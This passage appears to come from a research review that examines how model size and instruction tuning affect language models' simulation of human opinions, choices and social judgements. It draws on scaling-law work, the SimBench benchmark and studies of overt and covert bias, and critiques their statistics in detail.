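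Sampling error also sets a minimum for the average divergence, which no amount of compute can remove. A sample of 30 people differs from its population by chance, so even a model that predicted the population's exact distribution would have an average divergence of about (K − 1)/60 from the sample, where K is the number of options. That is 0.05 for four options and 0.15 for ten. The minimum is lower for groups with more respondents.

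Ziems and colleagues describe their extrapolations as estimates of magnitude rather than precise forecasts. In support, they cite earlier work in which Held predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from runs with a 300th of its compute. That result is impressive for predicting ordinary text, but it is weaker support for a forecast about Myanmar, because Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the page for one model in that series, describes the training text as English-heavy with no multilingual coverage.

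Released models also depart from the training setup used to derive these laws. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues point out that scaling studies usually assume the most efficient balance between model size and training text, whereas developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. If parameters and text affect the gaps between groups differently, as they did for dialects, two models trained with the same total compute could perform differently for the same group.

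A safer reading of the Myanmar result is that more compute would probably reduce the error. At ten times the compute, the two versions give similar values, 0.23 and 0.27, which would put the best model for Myanmar about where the best model for India was.

### Predicting choices and later answers

Opinion surveys were one of three tasks that Ziems and colleagues tested. The second used Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. The model reads a participant's choices so far and predicts the next one. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, like a row of slot machines. Across the whole collection, the scaling law fitted even better than it did for the survey (r² = 0.97).

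Despite the average improvement, scale did little in several experiments. In six of them, the improvement with compute was not statistically significant, and one of those six had a slope of zero. In that experiment, the rewards were related to one another, so participants could use what they learned about one option to guess the value of another.

Perhaps the models simply hadn't seen enough examples to take up the task. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion, training each further on 16 million tokens of Psych-101. They then looked at the five experiments with the weakest scaling and, as a control, at two with strong scaling. In both controls, the largest model was significantly better than the smallest. Among the five weak ones, this was true only for an experiment on how students explore unfamiliar options.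 The other four covered:

- the related rewards just described
- choices between gambles, where people tend to avoid risk
- learning several tasks in succession without forgetting the earlier ones
- transferring what was learned in one task to another that may need a different strategy

The controls make it unlikely that the fine-tuning failed. A small gain could still have gone unnoticed, because the test set has only 520 transcripts in total, or about two dozen per experiment. Results from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters are also weak evidence about models with 70 billion. The published fine-tuning results cover only these experiments, so they don't show whether training on survey answers would help larger models more than small ones.

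The last task used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. Models had to predict a person's 2019 answer from that person's earlier answers. Loss again fell with compute (r² = 0.88), but slowly. The best released model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute.

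They also estimate a ceiling of 77% if current trends continue. They appear to get this figure by extending their straight-line fit between loss and accuracy to a loss of zero. A model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The ceiling therefore comes from extending the line too far. The prediction of slow progress doesn't depend on this ceiling, and people's lives may well be unpredictable enough to limit accuracy anyway.

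### Tuned models, free text and personas

The main experiments use only base models, because Ziems and colleagues wanted to avoid the narrowing of answers that comes with instruction tuning. This makes sense for isolating scale, but it leaves out the extreme probabilities that ruined Llama 70B's opinion scores. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which also uses the World Values Survey, reports that training after pretraining, including on survey answers, erases differences between cultures. A gain from pretraining could therefore disappear before a model reaches its users.

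Ziems and colleagues add that pretraining compute alone shouldn't be expected to predict how well frontier reasoning models, or models that can search for information and use tools, simulate people. On a separate benchmark of 45 models, including instruction-tuned ones, performance also improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. All the tasks here are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether larger base models write more stereotyped self-descriptions, as Llama 70B did compared with Llama 8B.

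The study also doesn't measure the steering effect, because every survey prompt contains a persona. Divergence could therefore fall because larger models use the persona better, or only because they know more about how people in general answer. For example, most people in most countries say that family is "very important", so a model could improve a great deal on that question while giving every group the same answer.

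## A benchmark of 45 models up to 405 billion parameters

Ziems and colleagues' scaling laws describe only base models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested base and instruction-tuned models on the same questions. Their 45 models run from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and include closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (The count includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini twice each, at different reasoning settings.)

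SimBench combines 20 datasets. Some record opinions, including OpinionQA, the American polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. In others, people chose between gambles, judged moral dilemmas, rated jokes or answered general-knowledge questions. For the general-knowledge questions, the model has to predict how many people answered incorrectly. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but every question is in English.

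The population test compares the model's answers with those of all respondents in 7,167 cases, with at most 500 from any dataset. The group test pairs questions with demographic groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, in 6,343 cases from five large surveys. Each group has at least 300 respondents. The prompt begins "You are a group of individuals with these shared characteristics", so the model answers for the whole group rather than as one member. Instruction-tuned models state a percentage for each option. For base models, the researchers read the answer probabilities.

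### Scores below zero

The score compares a model's error with the error of spreading probability evenly:

S = 100 × (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|)

P is the share of people who chose an option, Q is the share the model gives that option, and U is the share it would get if answers were spread evenly across all options. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread scores 0.

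Suppose people split 60/40 on a question and the model answers 100/0. The model's differences from people sum to 0.8, while those of an even split, which uses no information about people, sum to 0.2. The model's error is four times as large, so its score is 100 × (1 − 4), or −300. A confident model can score badly even when it picks the majority answer, as Llama 70B did on the Pew questions.

The formula would divide by zero on a 50/50 question, so for their published scores Hu and colleagues divide by the average error of an even spread over the whole dataset. That average is 0.335 on the population test, measured in total variation distance. The 100/0 answer then scores −19 instead of −300, so a few closely split questions can't dominate the average. But an even spread now scores 70 on the 60/40 question, so zero means "no better than an even spread" only on average over a dataset.

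The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its predictions were on average 0.191 away from people's answers, while an even spread was 0.348 away from them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions are closer to an even spread than to people, but that doesn't follow, because a score of 40 can come from overconfidence as well as from hedging. If people split 80/20 and a model answers 98/2, the first formula gives 40, although the model is 0.18 from people and 0.48 from an even spread.

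Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Nine of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other has 13 billion.

### Gains within families

Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. The table gives the overall score for each size that has an instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
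|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 | −20.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 | +8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 | +11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 28.4 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 | +11.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 | +12.8 |
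| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 | −23.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 | −4.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 | +2.4 |

The instruction-tuned Llamas fit the description well, gaining about 18 points per tenfold increase in size between 8B and 70B and about 16 between 70B and 405B. This is some of the best evidence that the overall match keeps improving well beyond 8 billion parameters. It is also the opposite of Lutz and colleagues' result for opinions, where the larger Llama did worse when measured by answer probabilities.

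The other families fit less well. Qwen gained 49 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 3B and 14B, but fewer than 10 between 14B and 72B. At the earlier rate, the 72B model would have scored about 56, twice its actual score. Gemma didn't improve between 12B and 27B.

Size helped base models much less. Qwen's base models gained only 4.5 points between 3B and 72B, and Llama's score fell between 8B and 70B. That fall may not be real, because Hu and colleagues saved memory by storing the parameters of the largest base models in 4 bits each and those of smaller ones in 8. In a check on the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, switching from 8 bits to 4 added 0.006 to the distance from people, more than the 0.004 separating the two base Llamas.

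Hu and colleagues take the consistent gains with size as a sign that the models aren't just recalling published survey results. This is weak evidence, because larger models also tend to memorise more. Their stronger argument is that most of the data are in specialised files that ordinary web collection would miss.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues suggested that more scaling "may well lead to highly accurate LLM simulators". In the 2026 version, they report the same scores but warn of diminishing returns from size alone. The Llama results support the warning. At 16 points per tenfold increase in size, a score of 80 would require a model over a thousand times the size of Llama 405B.

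### Instruction tuning changes direction

Below 10 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered the score in all five pairs, by 10.5 points on average. Above that size, it raised the score in every pair except OLMo 13B, and the average gain over all eight pairs was 9.0 points.

Someone who tested only Llama 8B would conclude that instruction-tuned models predict people no better than an even spread, and that the base version is the better choice. Both conclusions are wrong for Llama 70B. Most of the small-model studies used instruction-tuned models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the range where the effect of tuning changes direction. A weakness they found may come from how tuning affects small models rather than from a lack of information about people.

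OLMo's developers also release the model from intermediate stages of tuning, so researchers can see at which stage the change happens. They train the model first on example answers, then on which of two answers is preferred.

| | Base | After example answers | After preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
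| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Training on example answers lowered the score at all three sizes. Preference training then lowered it by a further 8 points at 7B, but raised it by 30 points at 13B and by 9 at 32B. The reversal comes from the preference stage in this family, but three sizes of one family are too little evidence to conclude that this happens generally.

Base models were scored on their answer probabilities and tuned models on the percentages they wrote, which complicates comparing the two. When Hu and colleagues also read answer probabilities from the tuned models, every one did worse, and many scored far below zero. The difference in method therefore doesn't explain why small tuned models did badly. But the gains above 10B show only that a large tuned model's written percentages are better than a base model's answer probabilities, so a researcher who reads answer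 probabilities from a tuned 70B model shouldn't expect the same gain.

OLMo 7B had the best opinion score of the five models in Lutz and colleagues' study, but the finished version of OLMo 2 7B came last of all 45 models on SimBench. Its SimBench score was even lower when measured from answer probabilities, so the discrepancy is more likely due to the questions or the distance measure than to how the answers were obtained. A ranking of small models on one set of polls may not hold on another test, even for the same models.

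The best kind of further training also depends on model size. Other researchers fine-tuned Llama models on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments, to produce Minitaur (8B) and Centaur (70B). This raised the 8B model's score from 4.1 to 14.5, well above that of the general-purpose instruction-tuned model. It raised the 70B model's score from 1.2 to 8.5, only about half of what general-purpose tuning achieved.

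### Opinions are easier than choices

Scores vary widely between tasks, which a single overall score does not show. On the population test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, which is based on American polls, 48 on a survey of African countries, 45 on a European one and 20 on a Latin American one. It scored 6 on choices between gambles, −19 on jokes and −38 on the larger of two sets of moral dilemmas. Studies of small models that rely on American polls are therefore using one of the easiest tests for a language model.

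*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. On its own 100-point scale, models averaged 66 for security and privacy attitudes, and 56 for behaviour.

Some of the low scores reflect noise in the human data. The gamble questions average 17 responses each. If 70% of the population would choose one gamble, a sample of 17 people will typically miss that figure by about 9 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction of the population figure would score below the maximum.

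Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to reproduce antisocial or unusual views. The best models did score below zero on a test of Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). The paper also lists conspiracy beliefs among the failures, but all five leading models scored between 16 and 33 on those. The results by dataset cover only these five models, so they don't show which tasks benefit most from size.

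### Are named groups harder to predict?

Hu and colleagues compared how well the five leading models predict the general population with how well they predict a named group on the same question. All five models did worse for the groups.

| Model | Change for named groups |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −3.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | −3.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | −4.61 |

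All five losses are statistically significant, although two come from the same model. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are or how often they practise (−9.91), followed by political views (−4.97), religious affiliation (−4.83) and income or social standing (−4.51). It was smallest for age (−1.50) and gender (−1.24). The published breakdown has no figure for race, the attribute with the clearest losses in Occhipinti and colleagues' study.

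The researchers chose these questions because groups answer them very differently. They describe the penalty as a likely upper bound, and it would probably be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire. This choice of questions may also explain part of the result for religion. If religious and non-religious people disagree on many of the chosen questions, both groups' answers will be far from the average.

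The penalty compares scores against two different sets of people's answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of steering. Suppose a model's general prediction scores 40 against everyone but only 20 against very religious people. If naming that group in the prompt raises the second score to 35, the persona has improved the match with the group by 15 points, but Hu and colleagues would compare 35 with 40 and report a loss of 5. Their result shows that these groups are harder to predict than the population, but not that naming them makes the prediction worse. To measure that, they would also need to score the general prediction against each group.

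The general prompts also differ in how much context they give. The OpinionQA prompt places the respondents in the United States, while the prompts for the African and European surveys give only the year. If those prompts named the continent, the model would probably predict the population better, which would make the penalty larger.

### The group penalty and size

The full results don't show whether the penalty changes with size. Hu and colleagues report it only for the five leading models, and the developers of Claude and GPT-4.1 don't disclose the models' sizes. For the other models, Hu and colleagues give the average distance from people on each test. The percentages below show how much smaller that distance is than the distance for an even spread.

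| | Population test | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | .335 | .362 |
| Llama 8B | .321 (4%) | .318 (12%) |
| Llama 70B | .277 (17%) | .247 (32%) |
| Llama 405B | .237 (29%) | .225 (38%) |
| Qwen 7B | .292 (13%) | .332 (8%) |
| Qwen 14B | .247 (26%) | .270 (25%) |
| Qwen 72B | .229 (32%) | .246 (32%) |

Larger models clearly predict named groups better, but it's less clear whether their predictions improve more for groups than for the population. Llama scored 8 percentage points higher on the group test than on the population test at 8B, 15 points higher at 70B, and 9 points higher at 405B. Qwen's smallest model scored 5 points lower on the group test, but that gap had closed by 72B. The two tests use different questions, and only the population test includes the jokes and gambles, so these gaps can't be used to measure the penalty.

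As with Ziems and colleagues' survey results, the gains could come from broader knowledge of people in general rather than better use of the group's name.

### Consensus and divided questions

Instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agreed. Hu and colleagues sorted questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. They averaged the change in score from the base model to its instruction-tuned version over 13 pairs of models. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank as people became more divided, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.942.

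That correlation is so strong partly because it uses averages over 25 groups of questions. For individual questions, a regression that includes entropy, the dataset and the model explains only 17% of the variation in distance.

With two options, the turning point of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. That is close to the 75% majority above which putting all probability on the majority answer beats spreading it evenly. The turning point is therefore near where it would be if tuned models always put all probability on the majority answer and base models always spread it evenly. Real models are less extreme, and many questions have more than two options, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

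The trade-off seems to persist as models get larger, at least up to 70B parameters. In both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, the tuned version did best on consensus questions and lost its advantage as disagreement grew. A larger model's better average may therefore hide poor predictions on the questions where a survey is most useful.

Hu and colleagues also used mediation analysis to split the effect of tuning into the part that passes through the entropy of the model's own answers and everything else. Tuning reduced this entropy, which accounted for a loss of 1.74 points. Everything else added 6.46, for a total gain of 4.72. They attribute the 6.46 mainly to better instruction following, but it also includes the switch from answer probabilities to stated percentages.

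A single estimate is also misleading when the effect depends on size. The total is +4.72, but tuning lowered the overall score of every model below 10 billion parameters. The analysis doesn't separate small models from large ones, so it can't show whether small models lose more from narrower answers or gain less from tuning's other effects.

### Longer reasoning and newer models

Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could use 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher effort setting. Asking models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged (32.89 to 33.16). Hu and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning poorly imitates people's quick judgements, but they didn't test this. The comparisons also cover only small amounts of reasoning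 in a few models from early 2025.

The 2026 version adds no newer models, so its top score of 40.8 belongs to a model Anthropic released in February 2025. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide and overlap, at about 0.69 to 0.99 and −0.34 to 0.89. The first correlation gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, but the second is too uncertain to show whether progress in mathematics will help.

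*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) gives less reason for optimism. The researchers had models simulate the participants in social science experiments and measured how far the simulated effects were from the real ones. Frontier models were off by 1.25 to 3.90 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 for a model that the researchers had trained on human data. They attribute exaggerated effects in such simulations to answers that vary too little, since the size of an effect is the difference in averages divided by the spread of the answers. The experiments and the score differ from SimBench's, so the result doesn't show how a frontier model of late 2026 would rank on SimBench.

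## How models of different sizes judge people

In a test of social perception, a model judges a person from a name, a group label, a way of speaking or a short profile. These tests measure how the model judges a group's members, while demographic prompting has the model predict how those members would answer.

Most of the tests come from research on bias, and they measure how differently a model treats two groups, not how closely its answers match people's. Open bias (also called overt or explicit) appears when a prompt asks directly about a named group. Covert or implicit bias appears when the prompt only hints at the group or hides the question inside another task.

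### Dialect without naming race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and put them into sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For an adjective x, the score is

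q(x) = average of log [P(x after African American English) / P(x after standard English)]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The prompts never mention race. To measure open bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white".

GPT-4's associations were positive when the prompt named race and negative when it used dialect instead. In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the five adjectives most strongly associated with named race were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1%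 of those who used standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes by their stereotype strength. This is the average q of the adjectives that Americans applied to Black people in a 1933 survey, minus the average q of the other adjectives. Larger models had more covert prejudice and less open prejudice.

This finding is weaker evidence about large models than its wording suggests. Judging by the sample sizes, the study covers eleven models, split three, two, five and one across the four size classes. The top class contains only GPT-3.5. The other ten models have at most 3 billion parameters, so they are all smaller than the 8B models that later studies treat as small.

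GPT-3.5 is also the only model in the size comparison that was trained with human feedback. Its predecessor GPT-3, trained without it, had an open stereotype strength of 0.135, compared with −0.119 for GPT-3.5. The low open prejudice in the largest size class could therefore come from feedback rather than size. Covert stereotype strength was 0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5. This difference was not significant, although the paper's discussion describes covert prejudice as stronger in models trained with feedback.

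### Word associations

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that GPT-4 passes standard bias tests. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time on questions that the given information couldn't answer, such as which of two people is bad with money.

They then gave eight instruction-tuned models a less direct task, based on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. The model reads a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is the share of one group's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 is balanced and 1 is completely stereotypical. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them arts or humanities, and "boy" with seven,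 five of them sciences, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

Across 21 stereotypes, bias scores tended to be higher in larger models. Llama 2 Chat is the only series with known sizes, and its 13B and 70B versions were more biased than its 7B version. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are undisclosed, so their order by size is approximate.

A model that sorts the words at random scores about zero, so a low score can mean that a model has no stereotype or that it didn't detect the pattern in the list. Bai and colleagues similarly write that they don't necessarily want a model with a score of zero. Part of the rise in scores with model size could therefore come from larger models being better at detecting stereotypes that people hold.

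Their second test supports this reading. Models had to choose between two people, for example deciding whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models made biased choices, but the bias was not clearly related to model size. Within GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. For that analysis, though, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced its choices.

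### Llama from 1 to 405 billion parameters

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes, testing base Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters. In the covert test, the model chooses from ten names, five from each of two groups, to fill two blanks in a sentence that links one blank to a word such as "career" and the other to a word such as "family". In the open test, the same sentence names the groups, and the model rates how far it agrees. Each test's score is the share of trials with a stereotypical answer.

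Open bias fell with model size to 0.03 at 405B, while covert bias rose to about 0.72. Both trends depend partly on how well a model can do the task, so they support the 2024 pattern less strongly than they appear to. A small base model that picks one of the five levels of agreement at random would appear to endorse the stereotype 40% of the time. In the covert test, an answer that doesn't fit the format counts as free of bias, so a model that often fails to fill the blanks gets a low bias score.

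Random choices also score well above zero on the covert test. A model that picks two of the ten names at random will put a stereotypical name in both blanks often enough to score 0.28 on average (5/10 × 5/9). A model that always uses one name from each group, in random order, averages 0.50. Zhao and colleagues also tested six large instruction-tuned models. The models' covert scores for race ran from 0.27 to 0.46, no higher than unbiased choices could produce. Their scores for gender and occupation ran from 0.73 to 1.00, much too high to be explained by unbiased choices.

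The instruction-tuned models also complicate the trend in open bias, because the larger one is worse. Averaged over the six stereotypes, the open score is close to zero for Llama 2 70B and 0.21 for Llama 3.1 405B. The covert score also rises, from 0.50 to 0.68. These two models come from different generations and were trained on different amounts of text (2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens). Several of the base models differ in the same ways, so neither the instruction-tuned comparison nor the base-model comparison isolates the effect of size.

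*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found the same divergence across four generations of GPT models, though it did not compare them by size. It measured how much a model's decisions differed between groups. In the open test, this gap fell from 0.81 in GPT-3 to 0.08 in GPT-4o, while covert bias grew.

### Does the 2024 pattern still hold?

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested 11 newer models with questions the text doesn't answer. In one, two people are trying to remember details of a party, and the model must say who has trouble remembering. The correct answer is "unknown". The open version calls one person old and the other young, while the covert version mentions that one has wrinkles and the other smooth skin. Other cues concern gender, religion, region, wealth and caste. The researchers kept only cues that human annotators agreed on.

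The bias score is

S = (1 − U) × (2p − 1)

where U is the share of "unknown" answers and p is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model scores zero if it always answers "unknown" or if its guesses favour neither side.

| Model | "Unknown", open | "Unknown", covert | Bias, open | Bias, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 | .17 | .08 | .31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .86 | .21 | .06 | .39 |
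| GPT-OSS 20B | .86 | .31 | .06 | .34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .87 | .30 | .08 | .33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .94 | .20 | .04 | .28 |
| Qwen3 32B | .98 | .40 | .03 | .28 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | .98 | .68 | .02 | .10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .97 | .76 | .06 | .03 |
| GPT-5-mini | .89 | .42 | .12 | .09 |

Open models of every size still show a gap between overt and covert bias, but covert bias doesn't consistently grow with size. It rises from Llama 8B to 70B and stays level in the other two families. Overt bias is already so low at 7B and 8B that it has little room to fall. Vedula and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 50 models by Kumar and colleagues. They say in one place that it shows larger models don't have more covert bias, and in another that it shows they don't reliably have less. Both descriptions are compatible with covert bias having no trend with size.

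Llama 70B answered "unknown" slightly more often than Llama 8B, but its bias score is higher because more of its guesses were stereotypical (about 75% compared with 69%, by the formula). When the cue was irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the result doesn't come from a failure to understand the task, as it might with word lists.

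The three closed models have much less covert bias, and in two of them it is no higher than open bias. This is the clearest departure from the 2024 pattern. The results suggest that training can reduce covert bias, but they don't show what happens in the largest models. All three are their developers' cheaper models, their sizes are undisclosed, and Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 examples. GPT-5-mini still guessed in more than half of the covert cases, but only about 58% of its guesses matched the stereotype.

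Prompting also changed the scores, but the effect was not always larger in larger models. Telling models to be fair cut covert bias by 90% in Qwen3 32B and by 38% in Llama 8B. Five worked examples cut it by 79% on average across the open models, but Llama 70B improved least, and its score for caste remained at 0.56. Reasoning step by step lowered Llama 70B's overall score from 0.39 to 0.18 but slightly raised the score of Phi-4-mini, the smallest model tested.

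Two other studies reuse Bai and colleagues' word test without varying model size. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no open bias in seven models but covert bias against transgender people in most cases. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning reduces some covert biases. Results from models that answer immediately may therefore overstate the bias of frontier models, many of which now reason before answering.

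### Newer dialect tests

Dialect prejudice also persists in newer models, although the recent studies provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open models to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 sentences in four varieties of English. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average. All ten models showed this effect for roommates, and nine did for neighbours.

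The effects are small, and only modestly larger than the differences the same method finds between people who like red and people who like blue. Some opposite descriptions also became more likely together. For example, African American English raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean" for roommates. The paper does not analyse the results by model size.

It does suggest that models judge speakers more harshly when they find the dialect harder to predict, based on a correlation of 0.92. The correlation comes from only four data points, one for each variety of English. The suggestion also fits poorly with the 2024 results, in which larger models were better at predicting African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

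Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 8B, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the tweets in African American English as less articulate and less sophisticated. The difference grew when the model saw both versions of a tweet together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

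Which model is more biased depends on the measure. When tweets were rated separately, Llama 8B had the largest average gap between its ratings of the two versions of a tweet, ignoring direction. But DeepSeek-V3 had larger values of Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by how much the differences vary. A small model with erratic ratings can therefore have larger gaps but a lower d than a larger model with steadier ratings. The three models also come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

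Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect often left the bias as large or made it larger, and they present this as contradicting the 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and left the tweet in the prompt. A model could avoid insulting Black people as a group and still mark down a tweet that the prompt labels as nonstandard.

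### Why less bias need not mean closer agreement

A bias test has a fixed target, such as answering "unknown", disagreeing with a stereotype or rating two dialects equally, but demographic alignment has a target that varies with the group.

Suppose 30% of a group agree with a stereotypical statement. A model that never agrees gets a perfect score on a test of open bias but is 30 percentage points away from the group. A model that agrees 25% of the time scores as more biased but is only 5 points away. If larger models move from 25% to zero, their bias score improves while their alignment with the group worsens. If nobody in the group agreed, the same change would improve both.

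In the 2024 dialect study, for example, when the prompts named race, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described Black people more favourably than Americans had in any of the surveys used for comparison. In the latest survey, from 2012, the most common adjectives were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive". The models' open stereotypes almost never agreed with any of the surveys more than chance would predict, so although the models were less prejudiced than the people surveyed, they didn't reproduce those people's views.

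Covert scores don't measure agreement with people either. The survey participants chose adjectives for a named group and weren't asked to judge the tweets. So when Hofmann and colleagues report that covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded human ones, they are comparing models' reactions to a dialect with people's answers about a race. People's reactions to the same tweets might also be harsher than their survey answers.

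Reducing a model's bias can require making it agree less with people. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B to rate both versions of a tweet as it had originally rated the standard English one. Human listeners often judge speakers of African American English more harshly, so a model that fully learned to do this would agree less with those listeners. That may be what an employer should want from a screening tool, but the model would poorly simulate how the listeners judge people.

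### Thirty-four models and 198 people

One study, *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (August 2026), compares models with people directly. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues asked 34 models to rate how likeable and easy to be friends with 12 fictional students seemed, using a seven-point scale. They designed the student profiles to be attractive, mixed or unattractive by varying traits such as warmth, entitlement and aggression.

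The models agreed closely on how to rank the profiles. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.948. Repeated ratings by the same model were also very consistent, with an average reliability of 0.965. The models differed more in how high their ratings were, with averages from 3.87 to 5.09.

To compare the models with people, the researchers rewrote six profiles to describe employees and made a second version of each with the gender changed. For example, Dominic became Dominique, and only the name and pronouns changed. Fourteen models rated both sets, and 198 people each rated one. The averages below are for the set with changed genders.

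| Profiles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 |

People's and models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 in both sets, but the models rated attractive and unattractive profiles 44% further apart than people did. The correlation doesn't reflect this exaggeration because it stays the same when all of one side's ratings are stretched by the same factor. It was also calculated from only six profiles, written to fall into three clearly different levels, so any rater who recognised the levels would get a high correlation. Ordinary descriptions of people are usually less clear than these profiles.

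Mahmud and colleagues report no significant effect of gender, but their main test could not detect a general preference for men or women. The six original profiles were three men and three women, so switching every gender produced another set of three men and three women. If every model added 0.3 points for a woman, the average score of both sets would rise by 0.15 and the difference between them would still be zero. The human test could not detect a general preference either, for the same reason.

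A separate test avoids this problem by giving one profile, Alex Wilson, different pronouns. The models' average ratings were 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant. The direct evidence that gender makes no difference therefore comes from only one profile, which people did not rate.

The paper doesn't analyse model size. Since the models ranked the profiles so similarly, size probably makes little difference to the order when profiles are this distinct. It could still affect exaggeration, because some models spread their ratings more than twice as widely as others.

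The close agreement between models might suggest that a panel of them could replace human raters. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If all models share an error b and their individual errors have a standard deviation σ, the typical error of an average over n models is

√(b² + σ²/n)

For the attractive profiles in the table, b is 0.66 and σ is 0.41. The typical error is about 0.78 points for one model and about 0.67 for the average of 14 models. Averaging more models can't reduce it below 0.66.

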